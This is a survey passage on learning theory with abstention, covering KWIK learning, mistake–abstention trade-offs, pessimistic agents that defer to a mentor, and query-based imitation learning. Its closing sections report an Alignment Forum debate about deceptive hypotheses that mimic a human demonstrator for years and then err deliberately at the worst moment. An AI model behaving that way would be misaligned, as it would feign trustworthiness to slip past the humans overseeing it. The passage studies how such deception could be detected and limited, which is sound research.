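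A Thompson sampler draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the two-option problem, it makes a finite number of mistakes, proportional to the odds against the truth, much like the limit for a single-hypothesis learner. Leike proves that if such an agent draws a new environment at suitable intervals, the expected value of its policy converges to the best possible value. Under the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01, an obedient agent has about a 1% chance at each draw of picking an environment from the original mixture, without the added threat. If it then disobeys and receives any reward, that reward refutes ν.

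These guarantees require the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study Thompson sampling with two models that may both be false. They find that the agent may settle permanently on one model or switch between the two forever.

Li and colleagues' agent assumed that an unknown cost was zero because it was optimistic, meaning that it acted on the most promising hypothesis not yet ruled out. An optimistic agent tries the better option immediately, but it also tries every other option that might be good. If a million untried options all yielded 0, the agent would lose 500,000 units finding that out.

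The main objection to all these remedies is that exploring can itself be fatal. An agent that has never deviated from the policy its dogmatic prior favors can't tell whether the hell the prior predicts is real. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They add that its guarantee can mean little, because an agent in an inescapable trap may be doing as well as any agent could from there. Leike proves that Thompson sampling's average regret shrinks to zero, but only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

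*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes that the agent explore by temporarily handing control to a mentor. The expected number of exploratory rounds among the first T is on the order of T^(2/3) log T, so their expected share of all rounds shrinks toward zero as T grows.

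## Saying "I don't know" instead of guessing

An agent that hands control to a mentor declines to choose an action itself. Most of the learners described so far had to answer in every round. A learner that is allowed to abstain can avoid all mistakes, however strongly it believes a false hypothesis, as long as the true one is on its list. But with N hypotheses it may have to abstain N − 1 times, which is also the most mistakes a single-hypothesis learner can make when all N have equal weight. If the learner accepts even one or two mistakes, it can abstain far less often.

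### Knows what it knows

Li and colleagues called their 2008 framework KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". They designed it for agents whose actions determine what data they see, such as the traveler who kept taking the middle of three routes.

An adversary picks the true hypothesis from a set H that the learner knows, and then picks a case in each round. The learner either answers or says "I don't know". If any answer differs from the truth by more than ε, the whole run is a failure. When the learner abstains, it sees the right answer, sometimes with noise, so abstaining is also a query, like those that Bayesian imitators send to a mentor. When it answers, it gets no feedback. The learner must fail with probability at most δ, and the number of times it abstains must be bounded. In the basic case of yes-or-no questions without noise, it must never make a mistake.

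The enumeration algorithm meets these conditions for any finite set of hypotheses H. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers it has seen. If they all agree on a new case, it gives their answer, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. If they disagree, it abstains, and the right answer then eliminates at least one of them. It therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in H.

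Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight every night they attend unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is also there. Each night, the learner sees who is in the bar and either predicts whether there will be a fight or abstains. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the algorithm abstains at most 379 times. A learner that only memorized outcomes might have to abstain once for each of about a million possible groups of patrons.

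The algorithm ignores credences and abstains if even one hypothesis disagrees with the others, however little weight that hypothesis has. Someone using it who is 99.9999% sure of one false pair would therefore abstain exactly as often as someone who thought all 380 pairs equally likely, and neither would ever give a wrong answer.

This caution can lead to a very large number of abstentions. If each of 2ⁿ switches has its own n-bit number and one of them is faulty, a learner that predicts "not faulty" for every switch makes only one mistake. A KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, because any switch it hasn't yet seen might be the faulty one. With 40 bits, that is about 1.1 trillion abstentions, all of which could be avoided by allowing one mistake.

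Any KWIK learner becomes an ordinary one if it guesses instead of abstaining, and it then makes at most one mistake for each time it would have abstained. The example shows that the reverse isn't true. Li and colleagues give another case, in which the answer is yes only if every condition on an unknown list holds. With n possible conditions, an ordinary learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

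### How many abstentions a mistake is worth

In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum allow the learner up to k mistakes and tell it the right answer in every round.

Suppose a learner has a million hypotheses and is allowed one mistake. For each case, it counts the surviving hypotheses that support the less popular answer. If there are fewer than 1,000, it gives the more popular answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, whichever answer is right, so the learner can abstain at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and the enumeration algorithm can then finish with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions. The total is at most 2,000 abstentions instead of 999,999.

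For k mistakes, the learner starts with a threshold of s = |H|^(k/(k+1)) and abstains if the minority is larger than that. There can be at most |H|/s = |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions before the first mistake. That mistake leaves at most s hypotheses and k − 1 permitted mistakes. If the formula below holds for k − 1 mistakes, the learner needs at most k × s^(1/k) = k|H|^(1/(k+1)) more abstentions. Adding the two parts gives

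$$\text{abstentions}\;\le\;(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}.$$

The enumeration algorithm covers the case k = 0, so the formula holds for every k.

Sayedi and colleagues relate this to a well-known puzzle in which you have two identical eggs and want to find the highest floor of a 100-floor building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try every floor in order, starting from the lowest. With two, you can drop the first from floor 14, then 27, then 39, going up by one floor fewer each time. If it breaks, you use the second egg to try the floors you just skipped, again from the lowest up. You never need more than 14 drops. A broken egg is like a mistake, which leaves only a few possibilities, and an egg that survives is like an abstention, which rules a few out. A learner allowed k mistakes corresponds to a person with k + 1 eggs.

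The learner can shorten its steps in the same way. With a million hypotheses and one permitted mistake, it starts with a threshold of about 1,414 and lowers it by about one after each abstention. The numbers from 1 to 1,414 add up to about a million, so it abstains at most about 1,414 times, or √(2|H|).

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, prove a sharper limit for any k. The total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most the largest t for which

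$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\;\le\;|H|.$$

The table compares the two limits for a million hypotheses.

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on abstentions (Sayedi and colleagues) | Limit on mistakes plus abstentions (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 (refined rule) | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 10 | 38 | 20 |
| 19 | 0 (majority vote) | 19 |

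Allowing one mistake saves almost a million abstentions, and allowing a second saves more than a thousand more. After that the savings are small. If a mistake is as bad as 100 abstentions, then under the sharper limit it is best to allow three, and the total harm is at most that of 367 abstentions. A majority vote that never abstained could do as much harm as 1,900 abstentions. If a mistake is as bad as 10,000 abstentions, it is best to allow only one. If a mistake could be fatal, the learner has to allow none and may have to abstain 999,999 times.

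These rules require the learner to count hypotheses in every round, which takes too long if there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues give faster methods for some problems. Suppose some of 20 ingredients are harmful, and a meal makes a person ill if it contains any of them. There are about a million possible lists of harmful ingredients, but the learner only needs to track which ingredients are still undecided. If a meal contains no ingredient known to be harmful and exactly one undecided ingredient, the learner abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If the meal contains two or more undecided ingredients, the learner predicts illness. When that prediction is wrong, all of them are harmless. Each mistake settles at least two ingredients and each abstention settles one, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, all of them false alarms, and its mistakes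 and abstentions never total more than 20. An ordinary learner could make 20 mistakes, so this method is better in the worst case whenever an abstention does less harm than a mistake.

### The extended Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension, which is based on a tree of questions, gives the exact limit on mistakes for learners that must always answer. Li and colleagues asked whether KWIK learning had a similar dimension.

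Zhang and Chaudhuri defined the extended Littlestone dimension for yes-or-no questions. They mark each question in a tree with the answer that the adversary will reveal if the learner abstains. The dimension for k mistakes is the largest m for which some tree forces at least m mistakes and abstentions in total from any learner that makes at most k mistakes. When k = 0, it is the number of abstentions a KWIK learner needs. When k equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the two dimensions are equal.

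For each case, the optimal learner considers answering yes, answering no and abstaining, and calculates the dimension of the problem it would face next. A wrong answer would use up one permitted mistake, while abstaining would use none, but after abstaining the learner must assume that it faces the harder of the two remaining problems. It picks the option with the smallest result, and Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee a smaller total.

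The dimension also applies to infinite sets of hypotheses, where the trade-off can disappear. Suppose that at most three switches in an endless row are faulty. A learner that may make three mistakes never has to abstain, because it can predict that every switch works until it sees that switch fail. If it may make only two, the adversary can force it to abstain any number of times. A prior doesn't help here, because the learner must make at most two mistakes even if the third faulty switch is one it considered extremely unlikely to be faulty. In the earlier examples, a prior gave each possible truth its own limit on mistakes.

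### Noisy answers

If the answers are random, the learner has to abstain long enough to average out the noise. To estimate the probability that a coin lands heads to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, Li and colleagues' learner abstains

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

times. If the pump operator wanted to state the failure rate to within five percentage points, with a 1% chance of failure, they would say "I don't know" for 1,060 days.

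*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) describes a Bayesian learner that chooses among K hypotheses about a random sequence. It abstains on the order of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ) times, where ε is now the permitted distance between its forecast and the true probabilities. K appears outside the logarithm, as it does for the enumeration algorithm. A mixture learner that always forecasts has a total error that grows only with ln K, but it can't identify its bad forecasts in advance.

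The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* explains why this kind of learning interested researchers in AI alignment. A system that predicts people's answers to questions could use its predictions when they are reliable and ask a person otherwise. With 100 experts, it would answer only when all the experts that had predicted well so far agreed to within ε. The post adds that guarantees of reliability are hard to prove for anything much richer than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Language models can also decline to answer, but they have no explicit list of hypotheses to check for agreement.

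### When every hypothesis on the list is false

If the true hypothesis is missing, the enumeration algorithm can be wrong even when all its remaining hypotheses make the same prediction. Suppose that two bar patrons, Ann and Ben, both start fights, but the algorithm considers only one instigator at a time. On a night when Ann is there alone, the hypotheses make different predictions, so the algorithm abstains. It then observes a fight and concludes that Ann is the instigator. On a night when Ben is there alone, every remaining hypothesis predicts peace, so the algorithm wrongly predicts no fight. Under the KWIK rules it gets no feedback on that prediction, so it will make the same mistake every time Ben comes alone.

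In a yes-or-no problem, this algorithm can never detect that the truth is missing from its list of hypotheses. It gets the answer only when its hypotheses disagree, and then at least one of them must be right about that case. An algorithm that is supposed to make no mistakes can therefore make an unlimited number. Balsubramani notes that requiring no mistakes doesn't make sense when the truth is outside the list.

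In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) drop the assumption that the set of hypotheses contains the truth (hence "agnostic") and require only approximately correct answers. They prove that an efficient learner of this kind still makes an efficient reinforcement learning agent (one that learns to act from rewards). But they find that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

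Zhang and Chaudhuri study how often a learner must say "I don't know" when the truth differs from some hypothesis in its set on at most l cases. A learner that allows fewer than l mistakes may have to say it an unlimited number of times, even if its set contains only one hypothesis, because any new case might be an exception. For some infinite sets with Littlestone dimension d, it has to allow at least l + d mistakes to avoid this.

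If a finite set H is nearly right in this sense and k is at least l, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is at most

$$e\,(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-l)},$$

where e is about 2.72. With a million hypotheses and two exceptions, a learner that allows two mistakes has a limit of about 8.2 million. Allowing seven mistakes lowers it to about 217. These guarantees require the learner to see the right answer in every round, including those in which it answered.

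### Abstentions that hide the answer

In KWIK learning, the learner gets information when it abstains, but in practice abstaining may prevent it from getting any. A bank that declines a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that incur a fixed loss c for each abstention and don't see the right answer afterward. Abstaining is then like the familiar option in the two-option problem, which gives a known payoff and no evidence about the alternative.

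Each of their K experts combines a prediction rule with a rule for when to abstain. When the learner answers, it finds out how every expert would have done. When it abstains, it learns only the loss of the experts that also abstained, which is always c. The learner picks experts at random according to their estimated losses, and adjusts these estimates for how likely it was to observe each loss. After T rounds its expected regret is at most

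$$\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T\ln K}.$$

With a million experts, a million rounds and an abstention penalty of 0.1, the limit is about 5,300. The comparable limit for a learner that sees every answer is about 2,600, so hiding the answers roughly doubles the limit without changing how it grows.

### Giving more than one answer

A learner can also admit partial ignorance by naming several possible outcomes. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies such learners. Their hypotheses also allow several outcomes. For example, a theory of how a car moves has to allow several if it doesn't cover what the driver will decide. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the actual outcome isn't among those it named. It makes an underconfidence mistake if it named an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out, so it can't succeed by always naming every outcome.

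The learner sees its overconfidence mistakes, but it may never find out about the others. Suppose one lamp in an endless row is always on, while any other lamp may be on or off whenever the learner looks at it. In each round, the learner says which states are possible for one lamp and then sees that lamp's state. If it says "on or off" about the lamp that is always on, it makes a mistake, but it sees only that the lamp is on, which could be true of any lamp.

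One strategy is to say "on or off" until a lamp has been on 1,000 times and never off, and to say "on" after that. In a million rounds, the special lamp causes at most 1,000 underconfidence mistakes. The other lamps cause at most 999 overconfidence mistakes, because each mistake requires 1,000 earlier rounds in which that lamp was on, and it can happen only once per lamp. The total is at most 1,999, or about twice the square root of the number of rounds.

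Kosoy proves that the best possible limit over N rounds always stays below a constant, grows roughly with √N, or equals N. The lamps are an example of the second case, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000 mistakes on them in a million rounds. Ordinary online learning has only the first and third cases.

A finite list of hypotheses doesn't restore the logarithmic limit on mistakes. For a row of n lamps, the best limit is n − 1 mistakes given enough rounds, compared with about log₂ n for an ordinary vote. Kosoy also shows that these limits cover an older problem called apple tasting, in which the learner sees the right answer only when it predicts yes, just as a taster can judge an apple only by biting into it.

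### Streams with injected cases

Worst-case limits on abstentions are so high because an adversary chooses every case. In 2023 Surbhi Goel and colleagues proposed a milder model. Some rounds are clean, meaning the case is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In the others, an adversary can inject any case. The learner can't tell which rounds are clean, but the answers it receives are always correct. Mistakes count in every round, while abstentions count only in clean rounds, where abstaining means failing to handle an ordinary case.

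*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) determines how many errors of each kind a learner has to make. It measures the richness of a set of hypotheses by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the hypotheses can produce every combination of answers. Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension, d, of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite, and an adversary who chose every case could force a mistake in every round.

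If the learner knows the clean distribution, it can choose any positive number β and guarantee, over T rounds,

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected clean abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

For thresholds and a million rounds, setting β to a million gives at most 48 mistakes and at most two clean abstentions on average. Setting β to 1,000 halves the limit on mistakes to 24 but raises the limit on average clean abstentions to 2,000.

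The learner keeps a measure of how much ambiguity remains. For thresholds this is 1 + βr, where r is the probability that a clean case falls in the range where the threshold might still be. The learner calculates what the measure would become if the correct answer were yes and if it were no. If both values are more than three-quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more ambiguity, so a mistake cuts the measure by at least a quarter. The measure starts at 1 + β or less and can't fall below 1, so the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically with β. The argument is much the same as for a weighted vote.

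For thresholds, the rule makes the learner abstain only when r is below 1/β. The adversary can inject any number of cases into that narrow range, but the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on them, and clean cases almost never fall there.

If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, the price is much higher. For an adversary that fixes the injected cases in advance, Blanchard and colleagues give a learner with

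$$\text{mistakes}=O(T^{\alpha}),\qquad \text{expected clean abstentions}=O(d\,T^{1-\alpha})$$

for any α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The O means that the formulas omit constant factors. At the balance point, both numbers grow with √(dT). For thresholds and a million rounds, this setting guarantees at most about 6,900 mistakes, compared with 48 when the distribution is known. The best previous result for general sets of hypotheses grew with the three-quarter power of T.

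They also prove that no learner can improve on these rates for every set of hypotheses. Their proof divides the T rounds into L blocks of b rounds. Each block has its own b possible cases, and the answer is yes for exactly one of them. When a new case appears before the yes case has been found, any answer has at least a 1/b chance of being wrong, so a learner that always answers makes a number of mistakes proportional to L. The adversary secretly picks one block at random to be the clean one. The learner can't tell which block is clean, so if it abstains on the risky cases, it makes a number of clean abstentions proportional to b. Since L × b = T, changing the block size lowers one number only by raising the other.

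Blanchard and colleagues prove that the expected total of mistakes and clean abstentions is at least √(dT)/1,024 in the worst case. This lower bound shows how the total grows, but it is not informative for small numbers. For d = 1 and a million rounds, it is only about one mistake or abstention.

The learner doesn't need to see the right answer after abstaining. A version that uses answers only after mistakes achieves the same rates, with an additional term on the order of d(log T)³ for clean abstentions. An adversary that reacts to earlier rounds is harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues come close to the same trade-off for sets of hypotheses with extra structure, such as linear classifiers, but it is unknown whether every set with a finite VC dimension allows it. Their methods also typically take time exponential in d, so they are not yet practical for rich sets of hypotheses.

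## Cautious Bayesian learners and the dispute over their cost

If the list of hypotheses is infinite, some surviving hypothesis almost always disagrees with the rest, so the enumeration algorithm may never answer. A Bayesian learner can instead consider only the hypotheses with enough credence, act when they all agree, and ask a mentor when they don't. Confidence in a false hypothesis then does little harm as long as the true one also has enough credence to be considered. In 2021, AI alignment researchers argued at length about how many queries such a learner would need.

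### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case. It collects hypotheses about the world, starting with those it gives the most credence, until their total credence exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

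Suppose a familiar action always yields a reward of 0.5. The agent has 60% credence that a new action yields 1 and 36% credence that it yields 0. An ordinary agent tries the new action, because its expected reward is at least 0.6. An agent with β at 95% consults both hypotheses, finds that the new action could yield 0, and stays with the familiar one.

Such an agent would never explore on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy, at random according to its credences, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true. The mentor chooses the action if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

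If the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, the probability that the agent queries the mentor shrinks to zero, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

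The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before and that is simple enough for the agent's hypotheses to detect. The designers don't need to be able to describe it. If w is the prior weight of the true world, then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

The proof uses a hypothetical twin of the true world, much like the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The twin is identical to the true world until E happens, then gives a reward of zero forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of the agent's credences in them stays at its initial value, c_E. If the twin is among the hypotheses the agent consults, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, it asks the mentor.

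The agent always consults the twin if its credence in the twin is above 1 − β. Bad luck can lower the agent's credence in the true world, and its credence in the twin falls too. But the chance that the credence in the true world ever drops to a fraction f of its initial value is at most f, which gives the formula.

The guarantee applies to good events too, so the agent would be unlikely to produce the first cure for a disease unless its mentor took the decisive step.

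The required pessimism depends on w itself, not on its logarithm. If w is one in a million and the twin starts with a thousandth of that weight, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. The agent must then account for every hypothesis with a credence above one in 100 billion when it plans. Letting the mentor act alone for an initial period helps, because the agent's credence in the truth at the end of that period replaces w.

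Cohen and Hutter prove what happens in the limit but do not bound how many queries the agent makes along the way. The later Golden Handcuffs agent, which also relies on a mentor, does have such a bound.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to a learner that has no rewards and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Their imitator has to learn in an environment that never restarts, whereas earlier theory of imitation mostly assumed restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash.

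The imitator has a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. It updates its credences only in rounds when it queries the demonstrator, because the demonstrator acts only in those rounds. In each round, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by credence and forms a top set. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its credence is at least α times the total credence of all hypotheses ranked at or above it. A smaller α makes the set larger and the imitator more cautious, but the set never has more than 1/α members.

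The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the leftover probability:

$$\theta = 1-\sum_{a}\;\min_{\pi\in\text{top set}}\pi(a).$$

Suppose there are two hypotheses in the set, A and B.

| Action | Probability under A | Probability under B | Imitator takes it unaided | Total, including queries, if A is true |
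|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 40% | 40% | 61% |
| Right | 30% | 60% | 30% | 39% |

The imitator queries 30% of the time. If every hypothesis were deterministic, it would act when they all agreed and query otherwise, much as enumeration does.

The first thing the imitator needs is for the true hypothesis to stay in the top set. Theorem 2 of the paper bounds the chance of this. If w is the prior weight of the truth, then

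$$P(\text{the truth is in the top set in every round})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

Setting α to w/100 gives a 99% guarantee because, as with the pessimistic agent, the credence in the truth has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses this result to estimate danger instead of imitating anyone. If the truth is in the set, the true probability that an action causes harm can't exceed the highest probability given by any theory in the set. A theory with very low credence can safely be ignored. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of one in a thousand and the guarantee is 99%, a theory with a credence of one in ten million can raise the bound on harm to at most 1%, even if it predicts certain disaster.

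Theorem 1 limits the queries. If |A| is the number of possible actions and θₜ is the probability of a query in round t, then

$$\mathbf E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\;\le\;|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The proof starts with a learner that sees the demonstrator act in every round. Building on Poland and Hutter's analysis of MDL, it shows that the average forecast of the top n hypotheses has a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. A hypothesis in the top set may have as little as a fraction α of the group's credence, so its error can be about 1/α times as large as the group's, and its squared error about 1/α² times as large. The set can contain up to 1/α hypotheses, so their squared errors can add up to about α⁻³ times the group's. The imitator, however, sees the demonstrator only when it queries, so a disagreement of size θ produces evidence only with probability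 θ. The bound therefore applies to the sum of θ³ rather than θ².

The bound in Theorem 2 effectively grows as 1/w⁴, although it looks proportional to 1/w, because the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is smaller than w. If α is w/100, the bound is about 24 million × |A|/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence "effectively quartic" and don't know whether it can be improved. If w is one in a million and there are two actions, the bound is about 5 × 10³¹. Halving w multiplies the bound by 16, whereas it would add only one mistake to the bound for a majority vote.

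The theorem guarantees that queries become rarer, but a finite sum of cubes doesn't limit their total number. If the query probability in round t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds and would never stop querying.

Cohen and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator act alone at first. If each demonstration rules out hypotheses holding half the remaining credence, about 20 demonstrations raise w, the credence in the truth, from one in a million to nearly 1. In the worst case, the demonstrations rule out rival hypotheses one at a time, as in Poland and Hutter's example, and w hardly rises. Even if w reaches one half, the limit for two actions is still about a billion.

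### How much worse than the demonstrator?

The imitator is meant to keep disasters about as unlikely as they would be if the demonstrator were in charge. While the truth is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action unaided than the demonstrator would be. Queries add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. In the table, for example, the 39% for "right" is 1.3 times the demonstrator's 30%.

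These factors multiply. If θ stayed at 0.3 for 100 rounds, a particular sequence of actions could become 1.3¹⁰⁰, or about 250 billion, times as likely. Theorem 5 combines this effect with the limit on queries. Let B be a bad event in the first t rounds, p its probability if the demonstrator took every action, and s the limit from Theorem 1. As long as the world responds in the same way to the imitator's actions as to the demonstrator's,

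$$P(B\text{ happens and the truth stays in the set})\;\le\;\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,p}-3\ln\ln\!\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^{3}}.$$

The limit shrinks toward zero as p does, and if the demonstrator would never cause B, neither will the imitator. But the limit shrinks extremely slowly. Even in a favorable case, with w at one half, α at 0.005, two actions and 100 rounds, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^−9,200. The theorem therefore provides no numerical protection against disasters that a human might cause once in a million years.

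The imitator did much better in a simulation. The demonstrator was a travel agent recommending restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent recommends a restaurant that has the feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses. A client quits if the recommendations so far favor some other set of probabilities over the client's own by more than 100 to 1. A client who always wants a star quits after one recommendation without a star.

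Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times for 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps. The imitator made 487 queries on average, and no client quit. About 12,300 of the steps required a recommendation, so the imitator made roughly 96% of the recommendations without a query.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the imitator was almost certain of the right probabilities for the second client's four features, which gave one recommendation a 22% chance. But hypotheses in the top set gave it anything from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest value, 11%. With equal prior weights, the limit from Theorem 1 would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum of the cubes couldn't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length. The simulation shows that the worst-case limit can be far too high, but none of its hypotheses was designed to deceive the imitator.

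### Do queries have to scale with 1/w?

Cohen presented the imitator on the Alignment Forum in 2021, in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that training doesn't select a model with its own goals. In a Bayesian learner, the danger is a hypothesis that simulates an intelligent agent. The simulated agent could predict the demonstrator correctly for years to keep the hypothesis's credence high, then make one false prediction when that would most advance its own goals. Until such a deceptive hypothesis errs, it predicts as well as the truth, so I. J. Good's evidence can't count against it.

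Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the number of queries must grow with 1/w even if the demonstrator is deterministic. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses and N decisions. In each decision but one, a different false hypothesis is the only one that rejects the right action. In the remaining decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one rejects it. The learner always sees one hypothesis disagreeing with the others and doesn't know in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to query about N times.

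A majority vote would make at most one mistake here, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. Christiano guessed that the true hypothesis about a human has a prior weight w below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which means a description of more than 100 trillion bits. If so, making a number of queries proportional to 1/w would be infeasible.

Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad, but found it "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. If the learner first observes a paragraph of text, at least half the hypotheses with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates a constant fraction of these hypotheses, the number of queries grows only with log(1/w). If observations ever stop doing so, the remaining hypotheses can all predict correctly and err only deliberately. The important quantity is then the ratio of their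 weight to the truth's, and Cohen thought a number of queries proportional to that ratio would be acceptable.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed an algorithm that makes this two-phase picture exact for yes-or-no decisions and deterministic hypotheses. It needs two numbers. The first, δ, is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The second, ε, is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all deceptive hypotheses. The learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. In each round it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and calls the total p₀, and does the same for 1 to get p₁. It then follows three rules:

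- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it answers 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it answers 1.
- Otherwise it queries.

An answer that leads by more than ε would still win without the deceptive hypotheses, and Kosoy assumes that a vote among the remaining hypotheses is safe.

To count the queries, let M be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. When the learner queries because the vote is close, p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε, so the side that turns out to be wrong has a weight of at least (M − ε)/2. Eliminating it leaves at most (M + ε)/2. In other words, each query at least halves the amount by which M exceeds ε. After log₂(1/ε) queries, M is at most 2ε. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left, and every further query eliminates one or more. The total is therefore at most about

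$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

which Kosoy gives as log(1/ε) + ε/δ, leaving out constant factors. If δ is one in a billion and ε is one in a million, the learner makes at most about 2,020 queries. Enumeration could need a billion.

Ordinary false hypotheses add only a logarithmic number of queries, however many there are, but deceptive ones can add one query each. Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for deterministic humans, and expected something like (ε/δ)² for humans who act at random. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend easily to the random case, because probabilities that shrink toward zero can still have an infinite sum.

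### How much weight do deceptive hypotheses have?

The next dispute was over the size of ε/δ, which Christiano thought could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If the models are a trillion bits long, a difference of 100 bits between an honest model and a deceptive one is only one ten-billionth of their length, but each bit doubles the ratio of their prior weights. A learner making a billion decisions a second would need 40 trillion years to make 2¹⁰⁰ queries, so in practice it would never stop querying.

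Cohen's best guess was that deceptive hypotheses are longer than honest ones. A deceptive hypothesis has to compute what the demonstrator would do and also when to give a false prediction, so removing the second part should leave a simpler, honest hypothesis. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. The shortest way to specify a human's behavior might be a program that searches for a good compressed description and then runs it, and such a program could contain an agent with its own goals.

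Kosoy first suggested that ε/δ would be small unless we live in a simulation, but later withdrew the suggestion. An honest hypothesis must describe the world and also specify where in it the learner's data come from. A deceptive hypothesis can leave out most of the second part, because the agents it simulates would pick a place where an attack is worthwhile. Kosoy proposed a prior that gives every hypothesis a large free allowance for such details, so that deceptive hypotheses would no longer gain an advantage by leaving them out. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap in the prior.

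Cohen also pointed out that weight alone doesn't cause queries. Even if a deceptive hypothesis has a million times the weight of the truth, one query eliminates it when it errs. The pump operator's overconfidence likewise led to few mistakes if the hypothesis predicted no failures. Christiano answered that if a deceptive hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the truth, padding it with extra bits produces around 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive hypotheses that are also shorter than the truth. If the padding is meaningless, all these copies err in the same round and a single query removes them. But the extra bits could also specify a different round for each copy to err in.

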